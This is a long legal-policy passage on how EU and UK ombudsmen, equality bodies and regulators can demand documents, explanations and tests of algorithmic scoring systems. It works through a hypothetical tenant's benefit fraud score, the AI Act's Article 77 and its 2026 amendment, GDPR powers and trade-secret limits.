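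The text did not say whom the body should ask, but the EDPB and EDPS, which represent the EU's data protection authorities, read it as allowing direct requests to providers and deployers. The body only had to inform the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act. The body did not have to give detailed reasons, as the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission argued in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025).

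If the documents were not enough to establish whether an operator had infringed fundamental rights, the body could make a reasoned request for a technical test. The regulator then had to organise the test within a reasonable time and involve the body closely. The body had to keep what it received confidential. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler note that this could stop it from sharing important information with civil society groups. The article did not specify how an equality body could use the documents in a lawsuit on Ms A's behalf.

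Another weakness is that a body can only ask about problems it already knows of. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler point out that providers must report risks to the regulator but not to the bodies that protect fundamental rights. The regulator has to pass some of this on. For example, Digital Austria's government guide *Artificial Intelligence* says that the regulator must consult these bodies if a high-risk system complies with the Act but still endangers fundamental rights. IHREC wants regulators to pass on early signs of risk too, before deciding whether to investigate.

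### The 2026 amendment

The EU rewrote the article through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), part of a package meant to simplify its digital laws. The table compares the two versions, which appear together in *Article 77*, a page in an online edition of the Act.

| | As adopted in 2024 | Since 27 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the body asks | Not stated | The market surveillance authority |
| What it can request | Documentation | Information or documentation |
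| Systems covered | High-risk uses in Annex III | No such limit |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language; machine-readable and electronic |
| Condition | Access is necessary for the body's mandate | The same |
| The regulator's duty | None for documents; the body informs it of requests | To give access without undue delay, asking the provider or deployer for the material where necessary |
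| Technical testing | On a reasoned request, if the documents are insufficient | The same |
| Confidentiality | Article 78 applies | The same |

Ms A's equality body would now write to the regulator, which would obtain the company's documents and pass them on. The machine-readable format is a practical improvement, because 10,000 scores are hard to analyse in a scanned document. The regulator and the equality body must also help each other and exchange information where effective enforcement requires it.

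IHREC welcomed the removal of the Annex III limit. The change could help Ms A, whose city might argue that its score falls outside Annex III. That argument could have defeated the whole request under the old text, but the new text lets the body at least ask the regulator what it knows. There may be little to obtain, because the Act requires few documents about systems that are not high-risk. The right to request a test still covers only high-risk systems.

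The parties may also disagree about how much say the body has in a test. According to IHREC, "close involvement" under the European Commission's draft guidance meant consulting the body about the test plan, sharing detailed results and having a contact person present during the test. IHREC wanted the body involved at every stage. The plan matters most, because a regulator that tested only 50 tenants from each group would probably miss the four-point gap in Ms A's city. The equality body needs to be able to insist on a larger sample before the test begins.

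IHREC also argued that documents a body cannot understand are insufficient by definition, so a body that receives them should be entitled to a test. This is sensible, because otherwise a company could delay a test by sending thousands of pages of technical material. IHREC thinks the body should be able to ask for raw data, a version that lawyers can follow, or both.

### Whether the regulator is a gatekeeper

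IHREC objected that the amendment would let the regulator delay requests or filter what it passes on. The networks Equinet and ENNHRI made the same objection in a statement of March 2026, adding that the change would give regulators more work and could conflict with the directives on equality bodies. The Dutch commission, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens, forwarded the statement to the senate with its *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026).

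These objections concerned the proposal, and the final text is better. It includes a duty to act without undue delay and protects data protection authorities' existing powers, both of which the EDPB and EDPS had requested. The civil society network EDRi was still disappointed. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026) argues that relying on regulators will complicate oversight, especially of systems that police and migration authorities use.

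The legislators presented the change as a clarification. According to Recital 36 of the amending regulation, these bodies keep any power they have under other EU or national law to ask operators directly. Recitals are not binding, but Article 77 itself now states that it does not affect the bodies' powers or independence. The EDPB and EDPS also saw some benefit in a central contact point, which would reduce the burden on companies. A small commission may also get better answers this way, because the Act provides for fines on operators that mislead the regulator, while the commission may be unable to punish them itself.

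However, the new text does not specify who decides whether a request is necessary. The EDPB and EDPS wanted the regulator to pass requests on without judging their necessity or proportionality. The legislators did not include that rule, and they made access "subject to the conditions specified in this Article". A regulator could take this as permission to refuse a request it considers unnecessary. A regulator that belongs to a ministry that promotes AI, as in the example discussed earlier, might also have a motive to refuse.

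How much a body loses depends on its other powers.

| Body | Its own power to demand documents | What the amendment costs it |
|---|---|---|
| Data protection authority | Extensive powers under the GDPR | Very little |
| Ombudsman | Usually strong against public agencies, weaker against suppliers | Little against the city; possibly direct access to the company |
| Equality body | Depends on how its country implements the directives | Little if national law gives it good access; otherwise a lot |
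| Human rights commission | Depends on national law | The same, especially in cases that do not involve discrimination |

The loss therefore falls mainly on the bodies that needed Article 77 most. Vogiatzoglou and Drechsler suggest that the legislators may have mentioned non-discrimination in the original article because equality bodies lacked investigative powers. But no body could ever use the original version, because the amendment took effect six days before Article 77 began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general starting date.

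Each body should have been allowed to choose whether to request an explanation from the operator or the regulator. A member state can still allow this by giving its listed bodies a right in national law to ask the operator directly.

### Documents that need not exist yet

A body can have a right to documents that nobody has to write yet. The amended Article 113 postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the duties to prepare technical documentation, keep logs and, for some deployers, assess the impact on fundamental rights. The regulation gives these dates:

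| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, including requests under Article 77 |
| 2 December 2027 | The postponed duties for high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | The deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

If Ms A's equality body asked the regulator for the technical documentation in December 2026, the regulator could lawfully send nothing. The body would do better to rely on other laws. For example, the GDPR may already require the city to assess the risks of profiling its tenants, and a data protection authority can demand that assessment.

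The amended Article 111 extends the problem beyond 2027. A high-risk system that is on the market before the duties start to apply is exempt until its design changes significantly. According to Recital 39, the relevant date is when the first unit of that type and model went on the market. If the company sold its first score in 2026, an unchanged version that another city buys in 2029 would still be exempt. Because public authorities use the score, the company and the cities would have to comply by August 2030. A private bank's older credit score has no such deadline, so the duties may never apply if its design never changes significantly.

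The legislators justified the delay by pointing out that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The EDPB and EDPS accepted that some of these reasons were at least partly objective, but worried that the delay would let more systems escape the duties. EDRi adds that companies now have a reason to put systems on the market before the deadline. Equinet and ENNHRI reply that the standards are voluntary and the legal duties do not depend on them. This is a good reason to have kept the original timetable for the duties to log decisions and document systems, since a company can record what its software did without waiting for a standard on how to make it accurate.

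The same regulation may make it easier to find discrimination in the meantime. Its new Article 4a lets deployers use sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The city may not give other parties access to this data and must delete it once it has corrected the bias. It could still send counts for each group to an equality body, and these are often enough to measure a gap accurately. But Article 4a does not require the city to look for bias.

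### The directives on equality bodies

Two directives adopted in May 2024 set minimum standards for equality bodies. Directive 2024/1500 covers sex discrimination at work. Directive 2024/1499 covers, among other things, racial and ethnic discrimination in areas such as social benefits and housing, and discrimination at work because of religion, disability, age or sexual orientation.

Under Article 8 of each directive, an equality body that suspects discrimination must be able to open an inquiry, after a complaint or on its own initiative. The member state must give it effective rights to the information and documents it needs to establish whether discrimination has occurred. A state may give these powers to another competent body instead, and may suspend inquiries while a court is considering the same case. After an inquiry, the equality body can issue an opinion or, if national law allows,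 a binding decision. It must also be able to take part in court proceedings.

Unlike Article 77, these rights apply to a simple points system as well as to AI, and to documents unrelated to the AI Act, such as the city's emails about choosing the threshold. They also do not depend on the dates in the AI Act. But they apply only to discrimination on the grounds and in the areas that the directives cover, and they do not expressly include the testing of software.

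The EU's Court of Justice held in *Jyske Finans* (2017) that a person's country of birth does not by itself establish their ethnic origin. If the software gives Ms A 7 points for being born abroad, the city could argue that this is not ethnic discrimination under EU law. The equality body would then need to show, with figures broken down by ethnic group, that the rule particularly disadvantages certain groups, or rely on a national law that covers national origin.

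Member states had until 19 June 2026 to put the directives into national law. If a state has not done so, its equality body cannot rely on a directive against a private company. It might try to rely on one against a city, because sufficiently clear and unconditional provisions can bind public authorities directly. But Article 8 leaves the framework for gathering evidence to each state, so the city would have a reasonable defence.

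In *Ein neues Gesetz für gestern* (2026), Lorch and Streitbörger criticise a draft reform of Germany's general equality act for ignoring algorithmic discrimination. One of their examples is a delivery company that locked a Black driver out of his work account because its identity check did not recognise his face. General rules against discrimination can cover such cases, but a driver who doesn't know how the check works will find it hard to use them.

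The directives also require states to give equality bodies adequate human, technical and financial resources. IHREC argues that this funding should match the extra functions bodies take on when they are listed under Article 77.

### Ireland's nine bodies

Ireland's list shows how many institutions can have a claim to the same case. It contains:

- the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission
- the Data Protection Commission
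- the Ombudsman
- the Ombudsman for Children
- the Ombudsman for the Defence Forces
- the Financial Services and Pensions Ombudsman
- the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán
- the Electoral Commission
- the Environmental Protection Agency

If Ms A lived in Ireland, at least the first three bodies could take an interest in her case. IHREC warned of duplicate requests, and of delay or inaction when a case falls within several bodies' mandates. It suggested a single national gateway for notifications and co-operation, which would pass information to every relevant body.

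Such a gateway would save effort, but it should not decide which body may pursue a case. The Ombudsman might be satisfied once the city restores Ms A's benefit, while IHREC would still want to know about other foreign-born tenants.

IHREC notes that bodies covered by Article 77 of the AI Act cannot see the restricted parts of the EU's database of high-risk systems, which contain entries on sensitive uses such as policing. It wants regulators to send these bodies summaries or redacted entries, because they cannot ask about a system that they don't know exists. According to EDRi, providers that exempt a system from the high-risk rules also no longer have to publish their reasons, or the countries where they sell it, in the public part of the database.

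### Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission

Article 77 does not apply in Britain, but the Equality and Human Rights Commission has broader powers in some respects. Under the Equality Act 2006, it can hold an inquiry into a general subject, such as fraud detection in housing benefit, without suspecting any particular city of breaking the law. It can investigate a city that it suspects of breaking equality law. It can also assess whether a public authority has met its duty to consider equality in its work.

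In each of these procedures, the commission can send a notice to any person, including the company that scored Ms A, demanding oral evidence or information and documents in that person's possession. The recipient can ask a court to cancel a notice that is unnecessary or unreasonable. A recipient who ignores the notice without a reasonable excuse commits an offence, and the commission can seek a court order. The commission can therefore seek evidence from the company without needing a regulator to approach it or an AI law to define the software.

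The main limitation is the phrase "in his possession". The company has to hand over any comparison it has already made between results for foreign-born and other tenants, but the notice does not clearly oblige it to make one if none exists, or to let the commission run test files. An EU equality body could at least ask for a test under Article 77 once the relevant rules apply.

The commission cannot state in an inquiry report that a named city broke the law, but it can open an investigation if the evidence suggests that one did. If an investigation finds unlawful discrimination, the commission can issue a notice requiring the city to prepare an action plan, which a court can enforce. The commission could sensibly start with an inquiry covering several cities that buy the same score, and investigate a city only if its results look suspicious.

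In 2022 the Equality and Human Rights Commission announced that it would look at how about 30 local authorities used AI in services such as benefits, because of concerns that software was wrongly flagging families as fraud risks. The commission can also support individuals. It helped to fund the claim of Pa Edrissa Manjang, a Black Uber Eats courier who lost access to his work account after problems with facial recognition checks. The company settled in 2024 and he received compensation, so no court decided whether the software discriminated.

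*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes the law on AI as patchy and confused. Many regulators deal with some of the harms, but none co-ordinates the others. The committee also objects that large technology companies can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The commission's power to demand documents from anyone helps it obtain evidence in such cases, but does not settle who is liable.

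### Completed investigations

Equality institutions have already made findings about algorithms. In 2018, Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal decided a case that the Non-Discrimination Ombudsman had brought against the credit company Svea Ekonomi. The company had refused a man credit for an online purchase, although he had a clean credit record. Its scoring system relied on statistics about groups and gave him fewer points because he was a man and spoke Finnish rather than Swedish. The tribunal found that he would have received the credit if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker. It prohibited the practice and threatened the company with a €100,000 fine if it continued.

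The reasoning is the same as in the test that changed only Ms A's country of birth, but here the scoring rules were simple enough to read, so nobody had to run altered files.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used evidence from outside the company when it examined how Facebook showed job advertisements. Global Witness, a campaign group, had bought advertisements for real jobs without asking Facebook to target men or women, and checked who saw them. Facebook mainly showed "typically female professions" to women, according to Dotto's *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*. On 18 February 2025 the institute found that Meta's Irish company, which provides Facebook in the Netherlands, had indirectly discriminated on the basis of gender.

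The institute could find discrimination without explaining how Meta's algorithm chose its audience. Prakken d'Oliveira's *The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights rules that Meta's algorithm engages in prohibited indirect gender discrimination*, a summary by the complainants' lawyers, says that the experiments created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to rebut. The institute also held that Meta had a duty to monitor its algorithm for stereotyping and counteract it. This duty matters because a company that has to look for bias will have records that a reviewing body can later request.

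France's Défenseur des droits, which is both an ombudsman and an equality body, reached a similar conclusion about Facebook's job advertisements on 10 October 2025. Meta rejected the finding, according to Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025). Neither the French nor the Dutch finding was binding in itself, unlike the Finnish tribunal's prohibition. An equality body without binding powers may have to persuade a court to reach the same conclusion, so it should keep its test data and methods in a form that a judge can examine.

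Organisations that use automated systems sometimes ask an equality body for advice themselves. The Dutch dating app Breeze suspected that its matching algorithm disadvantaged people with dark skin or a non-Dutch background, and asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust the algorithm. In 2023 the institute replied that Breeze could do so, and that it had to prevent discrimination. A city that is unsure whether its fraud score discriminates could also ask for advice before using it.

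Anyone can test Facebook from outside by buying an advertisement and seeing who receives it, but this kind of experiment would not work in Ms A's case because nobody can send invented tenants to the city's fraud department. Her equality body would need the city to provide counts of the tenants it scored and flagged in each group, like those the Dutch institute had for the childcare benefit algorithm. When governments implement the directives, they can let equality bodies require an operator to produce such counts even if it has never made them. Otherwise, a city may be better protected from an inquiry if it has never checked its software for bias.

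## Data protection, product and platform regulators

An equality body that needs figures from Ms A's city usually has to ask for them, whereas some regulators can go to the city's offices and copy them. EU law gives powers of this kind to data protection authorities, the market surveillance authorities that enforce the AI Act, and the supervisors of large online platforms. If these regulators can see almost everything, legislators may doubt that an ombudsman or an equality body needs a right of its own.

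### Data protection authorities

Article 58 of the GDPR gives every data protection authority in the EU the same basic investigative powers. Each authority can audit an organisation, order it to provide information, and obtain all the personal data and other information the authority needs for its tasks. It can also enter premises and examine the equipment there, following national rules on searches.

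These powers cover both controllers, which decide why and how to use personal data, and processors, which handle data on a controller's behalf. The city is a controller, and the company that scores its tenants is at least a processor. The authority can therefore write to the company directly, whereas a body relying on Article 77 of the AI Act has to go through another regulator. Ms A's case might proceed as follows:

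1. Ms A complains, or the authority opens a case on its own initiative.
2. The authority orders the city to send the record of her decision, and the company to send its documentation and test results.
3. If the answers are incomplete or doubtful, the authority's staff visit the company and audit the system there.
4. The authority tells the city and the company which rules it thinks they have broken, and considers their replies.
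5. It can then order them to correct her data, change the procedure or stop using the score, and it may impose a fine.

A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The city may risk less, because each member state decides whether its authority can fine public bodies.

Article 58 does not mention explanations of algorithms. "Any information" is broad enough to include them, but a company could argue that it only has to hand over information it already has. The power to audit then matters more, because the authority's staff can compare the results for foreign-born and other tenants if the company never did.

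### The fine on Uber

In 2020 the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained about Uber to the French data protection authority, the CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to the CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch data protection authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, and the CNIL assisted. On 17 August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000, a little under half the maximum.

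Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software suspended drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. The Dutch data protection authority found that no person took part in these decisions, and that Uber had not told drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the practice, according to the EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

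Uber disputes the decision and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). It has appealed, and in October 2026 the EDPB noted that no court had given a final ruling. The fine may be overturned. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced by then had been annulled or were being challenged.

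The official summaries do not describe the evidence. The CNIL says that it took part in the checks and in analysing the results, but not whether investigators read Uber's code, examined its logs or worked from internal documents. The Dutch authority's earlier decision on the same drivers' complaint (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2023) gives slightly more detail, citing an investigation report that covered, among other things, the digital form drivers used to request their data. Other reviewing bodies would benefit from knowing which kind of access settled the larger case.

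Uber broke the rule because nobody reviewed the decisions. To prove that, the investigators may have needed little more than a log showing that accounts closed automatically after a warning. They did not have to find out how the software detected fraud, so a driver who was wrongly suspected knows that a person should have checked the case, but not why the software flagged them.

### Market surveillance authorities

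EU countries set up market surveillance authorities to check products, and the AI Act treats AI systems as products for this purpose. Ms A might struggle to find the right authority, because it depends on the system. For a benefit score, her country can choose which authority to appoint. If a bank's software had refused her a loan, a financial supervisor would normally be responsible. For systems that police and migration authorities use, the country must choose its data protection authority or one with similar guarantees of independence. In *Article 74. Market surveillance and control of AI systems*, Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou (2025) expect it to be "quite a puzzle" to work out who supervises what.

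The authority would start with its general power to demand documents and technical information about any product. The provider of a high-risk system must also give the authority the documentation and development data it needs. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, part of an online edition of the Act, the authority can examine the data remotely where this is appropriate and secure.

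The authority can obtain source code only as a last resort. It must give reasons for the request, need the code to assess compliance with the Act's requirements, and have exhausted other checks or found them insufficient. Suppose tests show that some tenants' scores rise when they move between two flats in the same building, and nothing in the documentation explains why. The authority would then have a good case for seeing the code that counts house moves.

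Article 74 does not mention a model's parameters, which contain the rules the software learned from data. The Act's provisions on the organisations that certify some AI systems before sale do mention trained models and their parameters, so the company could argue that the legislators left parameters out of Article 74 on purpose. The authority could reply that parameters are technical information, which it can demand under its general power without meeting the conditions for source code. The authority's reading is better, because otherwise it could read the program that trained the model behind Ms A's score but not the rules that model learned.

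A market surveillance authority can also buy a product under a false identity and take it apart to look for evidence. An inspector could in principle pose as a small city and order scores for fictitious tenants, which would help if a company's software performs better when it detects a test. Article 74 allows the authority to use this power "remotely", though Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou point out that the Act does not explain the term.

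They also criticise the access rules for leaving "relevant" and "necessary" undefined. A provider may no longer have the training data, and keeping it for an inspector could conflict with the GDPR's requirement to hold no more personal data than necessary. Matching powers to the level of risk is more familiar to product regulators than to bodies that protect fundamental rights. Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou suggest that a possible interference with a fundamental right should be enough to justify using the stronger powers. That would suit Ms A, because she could lose her home if her benefit were wrongly suspended, even though nobody's physical safety would be at risk.

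The high-risk requirements do not apply until December 2027 to systems that produce scores like hers, so no authority has been able to enforce them against such a score. Until then, an authority cannot meet the first condition for obtaining source code, because it cannot need the code to check compliance with requirements that do not yet apply.

### The EU's AI Office

In July 2026 the European Union gave its AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, sole responsibility for enforcing the AI Act against certain systems. These include most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a large language model, and AI that is part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities remain responsible for some systems of these kinds, including those that manage critical infrastructure.

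The company that scores Ms A trained its own specialised model, so a national authority would supervise it. If the city replaced the score with an assistant that a large AI company had built on its own language model, the AI Office would supervise that company, and a national authority would supervise the city. If the AI Office needed to examine the city's data, the national authority would have to assist it.

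If a smaller firm had built the assistant on someone else's language model, the national authority would supervise both the firm and the city, but it might not be able to get information about the model. Under *Article 75, EU AI Act*, it could then ask the AI Office for help, and the Office would have 30 days to supply any information it considers relevant.

The AI Office has a more explicit right to an explanation than the national authorities. Under the new Article 75a, it can order a company to provide access to its AI systems and explain them, and to keep any data and documents needed to check compliance. It can proceed in stages:

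- It can send a simple request. The company may decline to answer, but risks a fine if it answers misleadingly.
- It can demand the information by a formal decision, which the company can challenge before the EU's Court of Justice.
- It can inspect the company's premises, copy records, question staff and record their answers. Where national law requires a judge's permission, the judge checks that the search is not arbitrary or excessive, but not whether the investigation is necessary.

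Daily penalties of up to 5% of a company's average daily income or turnover can put pressure on it if it refuses to comply. The office can appoint outside experts and auditors, and recover its costs from a company that broke the rules. The power to recover costs would be useful to ombudsmen and equality bodies, because the cost of an expert can determine whether they test a system at all.

The new arrangement can also cause delay. A national authority that suspects a problem with a system under the AI Office's control has to submit a reasoned request, and the office has up to four months to say whether it intends to act.

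### Platform supervisors

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU's main law on online platforms. Its strictest rules cover platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission supervises these together with the Digital Services Coordinator, a national regulator in the country where the company is established. The DSA has unusually clear rules on explaining algorithms, although it does not cover a city's benefit system.

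Article 40 requires a platform to give its supervisors the data they need to monitor compliance when they make a reasoned request. Supervisors can also require the platform to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its algorithms. During an inspection under Article 69, the Commission can demand explanations of algorithms on the spot and record them. As part of its monitoring under Article 72, the Commission can order the platform to provide access to its databases and algorithms and to preserve documents.

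The word "testing" is useful because a company under a similar duty in Ms A's case would have to explain how it had checked the score for bias, and Rotterdam would have had to admit that it had never used its own bias-testing script.

In January 2025 the Commission used these powers on X (formerly Twitter), which it was already investigating. It gave X about four weeks to hand over internal documents on its recommender system, the software that chooses which posts people see, and on recent changes to it. It asked for access to some of X's technical interfaces so that its staff could examine content moderation and the spread of posts directly. The Commission also ordered X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms until the end of the year. Without such an order, a platform could replace an algorithm during an investigation and keep few records of the old one.

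In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million for other breaches of the DSA, including obstructing researchers' access to data. Article 40 also lets independent researchers obtain data from a very large platform to study risks to society, once a national coordinator has vetted them. The legislators wanted this outside scrutiny in addition to the Commission's extensive powers. An equality body cannot easily use the researchers' route, because applicants have to belong to a research organisation.

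### What these regulators can do that others cannot

| | Data protection authority | Market surveillance authority | AI Office | Commission under the DSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom it can ask | Anyone who controls or processes the personal data | Providers and deployers of AI systems | Providers of the systems it supervises, and deployers in the same group | Very large platforms and search engines |
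| Explanations | Any information it requires | Documents and technical information | Express power to order them | Express power, including how the company tested its algorithms |
| Data and code | All personal data and information it needs | Development data; source code on two conditions | The same, with a power to order access to systems | Databases and algorithms |
| Visits | Yes, under national rules | Yes, unannounced | Yes | Yes |
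| Question it answers | Did the organisation use personal data lawfully? | Does the system comply with the AI Act? | The same | Did the platform comply with the DSA? |

Few ombudsmen or equality bodies can demand documents from a public authority's supplier, inspect the supplier's computers or fine it for a misleading answer.

### One inspector or many

The case for a single inspector is mainly practical. Engineers who can test a model are scarce, and with one inspector a company trusts fewer people with its secrets and answers each question once. Two bodies that test the same score separately may also get different results because they chose different samples, and the city would then not know which result to act on.

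But a regulator has to choose its cases. PPC Land reports that the Dutch authority imposed fines in 0.03% of its cases between 2018 and 2023. Many complaints don't deserve a fine, so the low rate is not evidence of neglect. Still, the Uber drivers waited about six years, even with an organisation acting for them. In the authority's survey, nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for human intervention, so regulators that rely on complaints may also miss problems. A regulator could reasonably give a case about Ms A's single benefit a low priority, while a tribunal has to decide any appeal she has.

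Each regulator also examines compliance with its own law. The market surveillance authority might find that the company documented its training data properly and looked for bias as the AI Act requires, but the city could still be discriminating indirectly by using the score on its tenants. If no equality enforcement body saw the results, the inspection would end with a finding that the product complied.

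Relying on one regulator also makes everyone's access depend on one statute. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR to specify when organisations may use solely automated decisions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them. According to PPC Land, the analysis of Uber's conduct would have been different under that text. A change like this would give a data protection authority fewer reasons to investigate, and other bodies that depended on its findings would also lose information.

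The regulators may not be free to share what they learn. The AI Office can use information it collects under Article 75a only for the purposes of the AI Act. According to Recital 32 of the amending regulation, the authorities may reuse information between the AI Act and the DSA only if the company agrees, even though the Commission enforces both laws against the largest platforms. The duty to exchange information under Article 77 may not remove these limits. If an equality body received the AI Office's test results, its right to use them in a discrimination case could still be disputed, because it would bring that case under a different law.

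There is a fair reason for such limits, since a company that answers questions about one law should have a chance to respond before a regulator uses its answers to punish it under another. A better rule would let the second body use the material after telling the company and hearing its reply. In July 2026 the EDPB asked the Commission for a legal basis for regulators in different fields to exchange information, according to PPC Land.

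The EU's data protection bodies, the EDPB and EDPS, issued a joint opinion in January 2026 on the proposed changes to the AI Act. According to a summary on Mondaq, which publishes articles by law firms, they welcomed a duty on the AI Office and national AI authorities to co-operate, but wanted national data protection authorities to have a clear role as well. They did not ask for one body to carry out all inspections, but they supported closer co-operation between market surveillance authorities and bodies that protect fundamental rights, and suggested ways to clarify who does what. They have an obvious interest in keeping their own powers, but the uncertainty they describe about responsibilities is real.

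The final law only partly met these requests. It leaves the GDPR intact, and the EDPS still supervises AI that EU institutions use. But the new rules on the AI Office do not name national data protection authorities. Before restricting or withdrawing a system, the office only has to consult "the authorities involved in the application of this Regulation, where appropriate". Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou had already called the original rules on co-operation vague, especially about sharing information.

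Germany's competition authority relied on breaches of the GDPR when it acted against Facebook's owner. In *Meta Platforms* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a competition authority may examine compliance with the GDPR as part of its own case, but must consult the data protection authority and must not contradict that authority's decisions. If the data protection authority does not answer within a reasonable time, the competition authority may continue alone.

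Legislators could apply the same approach to technical inspections. A body that wants to examine a score would first ask whether a regulator has already tested it. If so, the body would receive the results and could request further tests. If the regulator refused, or did not answer within a month, the body could ask the operator directly. The operator would rarely face the same test twice, and no regulator could block an inquiry by delaying its answer.

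In Ms A's case, the data protection authority could test the company's model once. The equality body would decide how many tenants to include and which groups to compare, and the ombudsman would supply Ms A's file with the errors corrected. Each could then draw its own conclusions about the city from the same results.

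## Trade secrets, personal data and security as grounds for refusal

When a reviewing body asks about Ms A's score, the company may say that its model is a trade secret, and the city may say that its files contain other tenants' personal data. Both may add that disclosure would help hackers or show people how to avoid detection. These objections protect real interests, but good reasons for not publishing material often do little to justify withholding it from an ombudsman who is legally bound to secrecy.

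### What each ground protects

EU law treats information as a trade secret if people in the trade don't generally know it or have easy access to it, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The points that the model adds for each house move might qualify, because a competitor could copy them without paying for the research, but Ms A's own address history does not.

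A company can patent its method and still keep the code secret. *Against the Dehumanisation of Decision-Making* (Noto La Diega, 2018) uses the term "legal black box" for overlapping intellectual property rights that hide an algorithm, whether or not it is technically hard to understand.

A trade secret loses its value when a competitor learns it, but an ombudsman does not compete with a company that sells fraud scores. The company can fairly object to an outside expert who works for a rival or might soon join one, but it has no comparable reason to refuse review altogether.

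The city is right not to publish 10,000 tenants' files, and it should not send them to Ms A either. A reviewing body can usually work with counts, or with records from which the city has removed names and addresses. But if the city has only one tenant from a particular country, even a table that counts flags by nationality reveals that tenant's result. The equality body can safely see that table, but it should merge small groups before publishing it.

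Published code can help an attacker find a weakness, although Spain's Supreme Court did not think this justified withholding the code of BOSCO, the software used for electricity discounts. Security can also justify limits on confidential review, because a small ombudsman's office may protect its computers less well than the company does, and every extra copy of a model or database could be stolen. The company can therefore reasonably insist that examiners work on its premises or through a secure connection. It can also remove passwords from the code, since examiners can understand how the software works without them.

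The concern that claimants will game the score is more convincing for some facts than for others. Ms A cannot change where she was born, and few tenants would stay in an unsuitable flat to improve a fraud score. But if the score relied on an answer that nobody checks, such as the number of people in the household, a claimant who knew its effect could lie. The city may have good reason to keep that detail from the public, though it would do better to check the answers. The risk of gaming does not justify refusing confidential review by an ombudsman, who has no claim to protect, but the ombudsman must take care over what the published report reveals.

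Some companies have chosen to disclose their scoring rules. In April 2025, SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, announced a new score that people can calculate themselves from 12 published criteria, according to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*. Its older scores drew on more than 250 possible factors.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

The leading EU case on secrecy began when a mobile operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month. It refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated her as not creditworthy enough.

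CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that its trade secrets entitled it to tell her nothing more. It had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". In October 2019 a federal court ruled that this did not let CK understand how the agency had produced her score. The agency still gave her nothing new, but the city of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough.

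CK sued again, and the Vienna administrative court appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to disclose. The expert's list included:

- CK's data, and the value the agency gave her for each factor
- the mathematical formula
- the ranges within which different data counted the same
- scores that the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the rest

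The Vienna court wanted such a check because the information CK received suggested that her credit standing was very good, while the profile behind the refusal suggested the opposite.

The court referred the case to the Court of Justice of the European Union, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* on 27 February 2025 that CK had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied. She must be able to understand which of her data it used, even if the calculation is complex. Neither a formula alone nor a description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The judges suggested that the agency might only need to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency also had to explain how it had arrived at the profile behind the refusal, and why that profile differed from the one it had sent her.

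An operator could still mention Ms A's house moves and leave out her country of birth. Other people's scores, like those on the expert's list, would help her notice the omission, but those scores are personal data.

The judges treated such data and trade secrets the same way. An operator that believes the information contains either must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges held that EU law does not allow this, because the interests must be weighed case by case and a state cannot fix the result in advance.

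A claim of secrecy therefore changes who reads the material first, but does not entitle the operator to withhold it from everyone. The ruling is less clear about whether the authority or court that reads the material should also verify that the operator's account is accurate. The Vienna court had asked about this, but the answer mentions only weighing the interests. A data protection authority can still verify the account using its general powers. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts more disputes about when and how operators should hand material over, and more work for regulators.

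### How later rulings applied it

Within two weeks, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the credit agencies' trade association to draw its attention to the judgment. In April 2025 the LG Bayreuth (2025), a German regional court, held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrecy is no defence.

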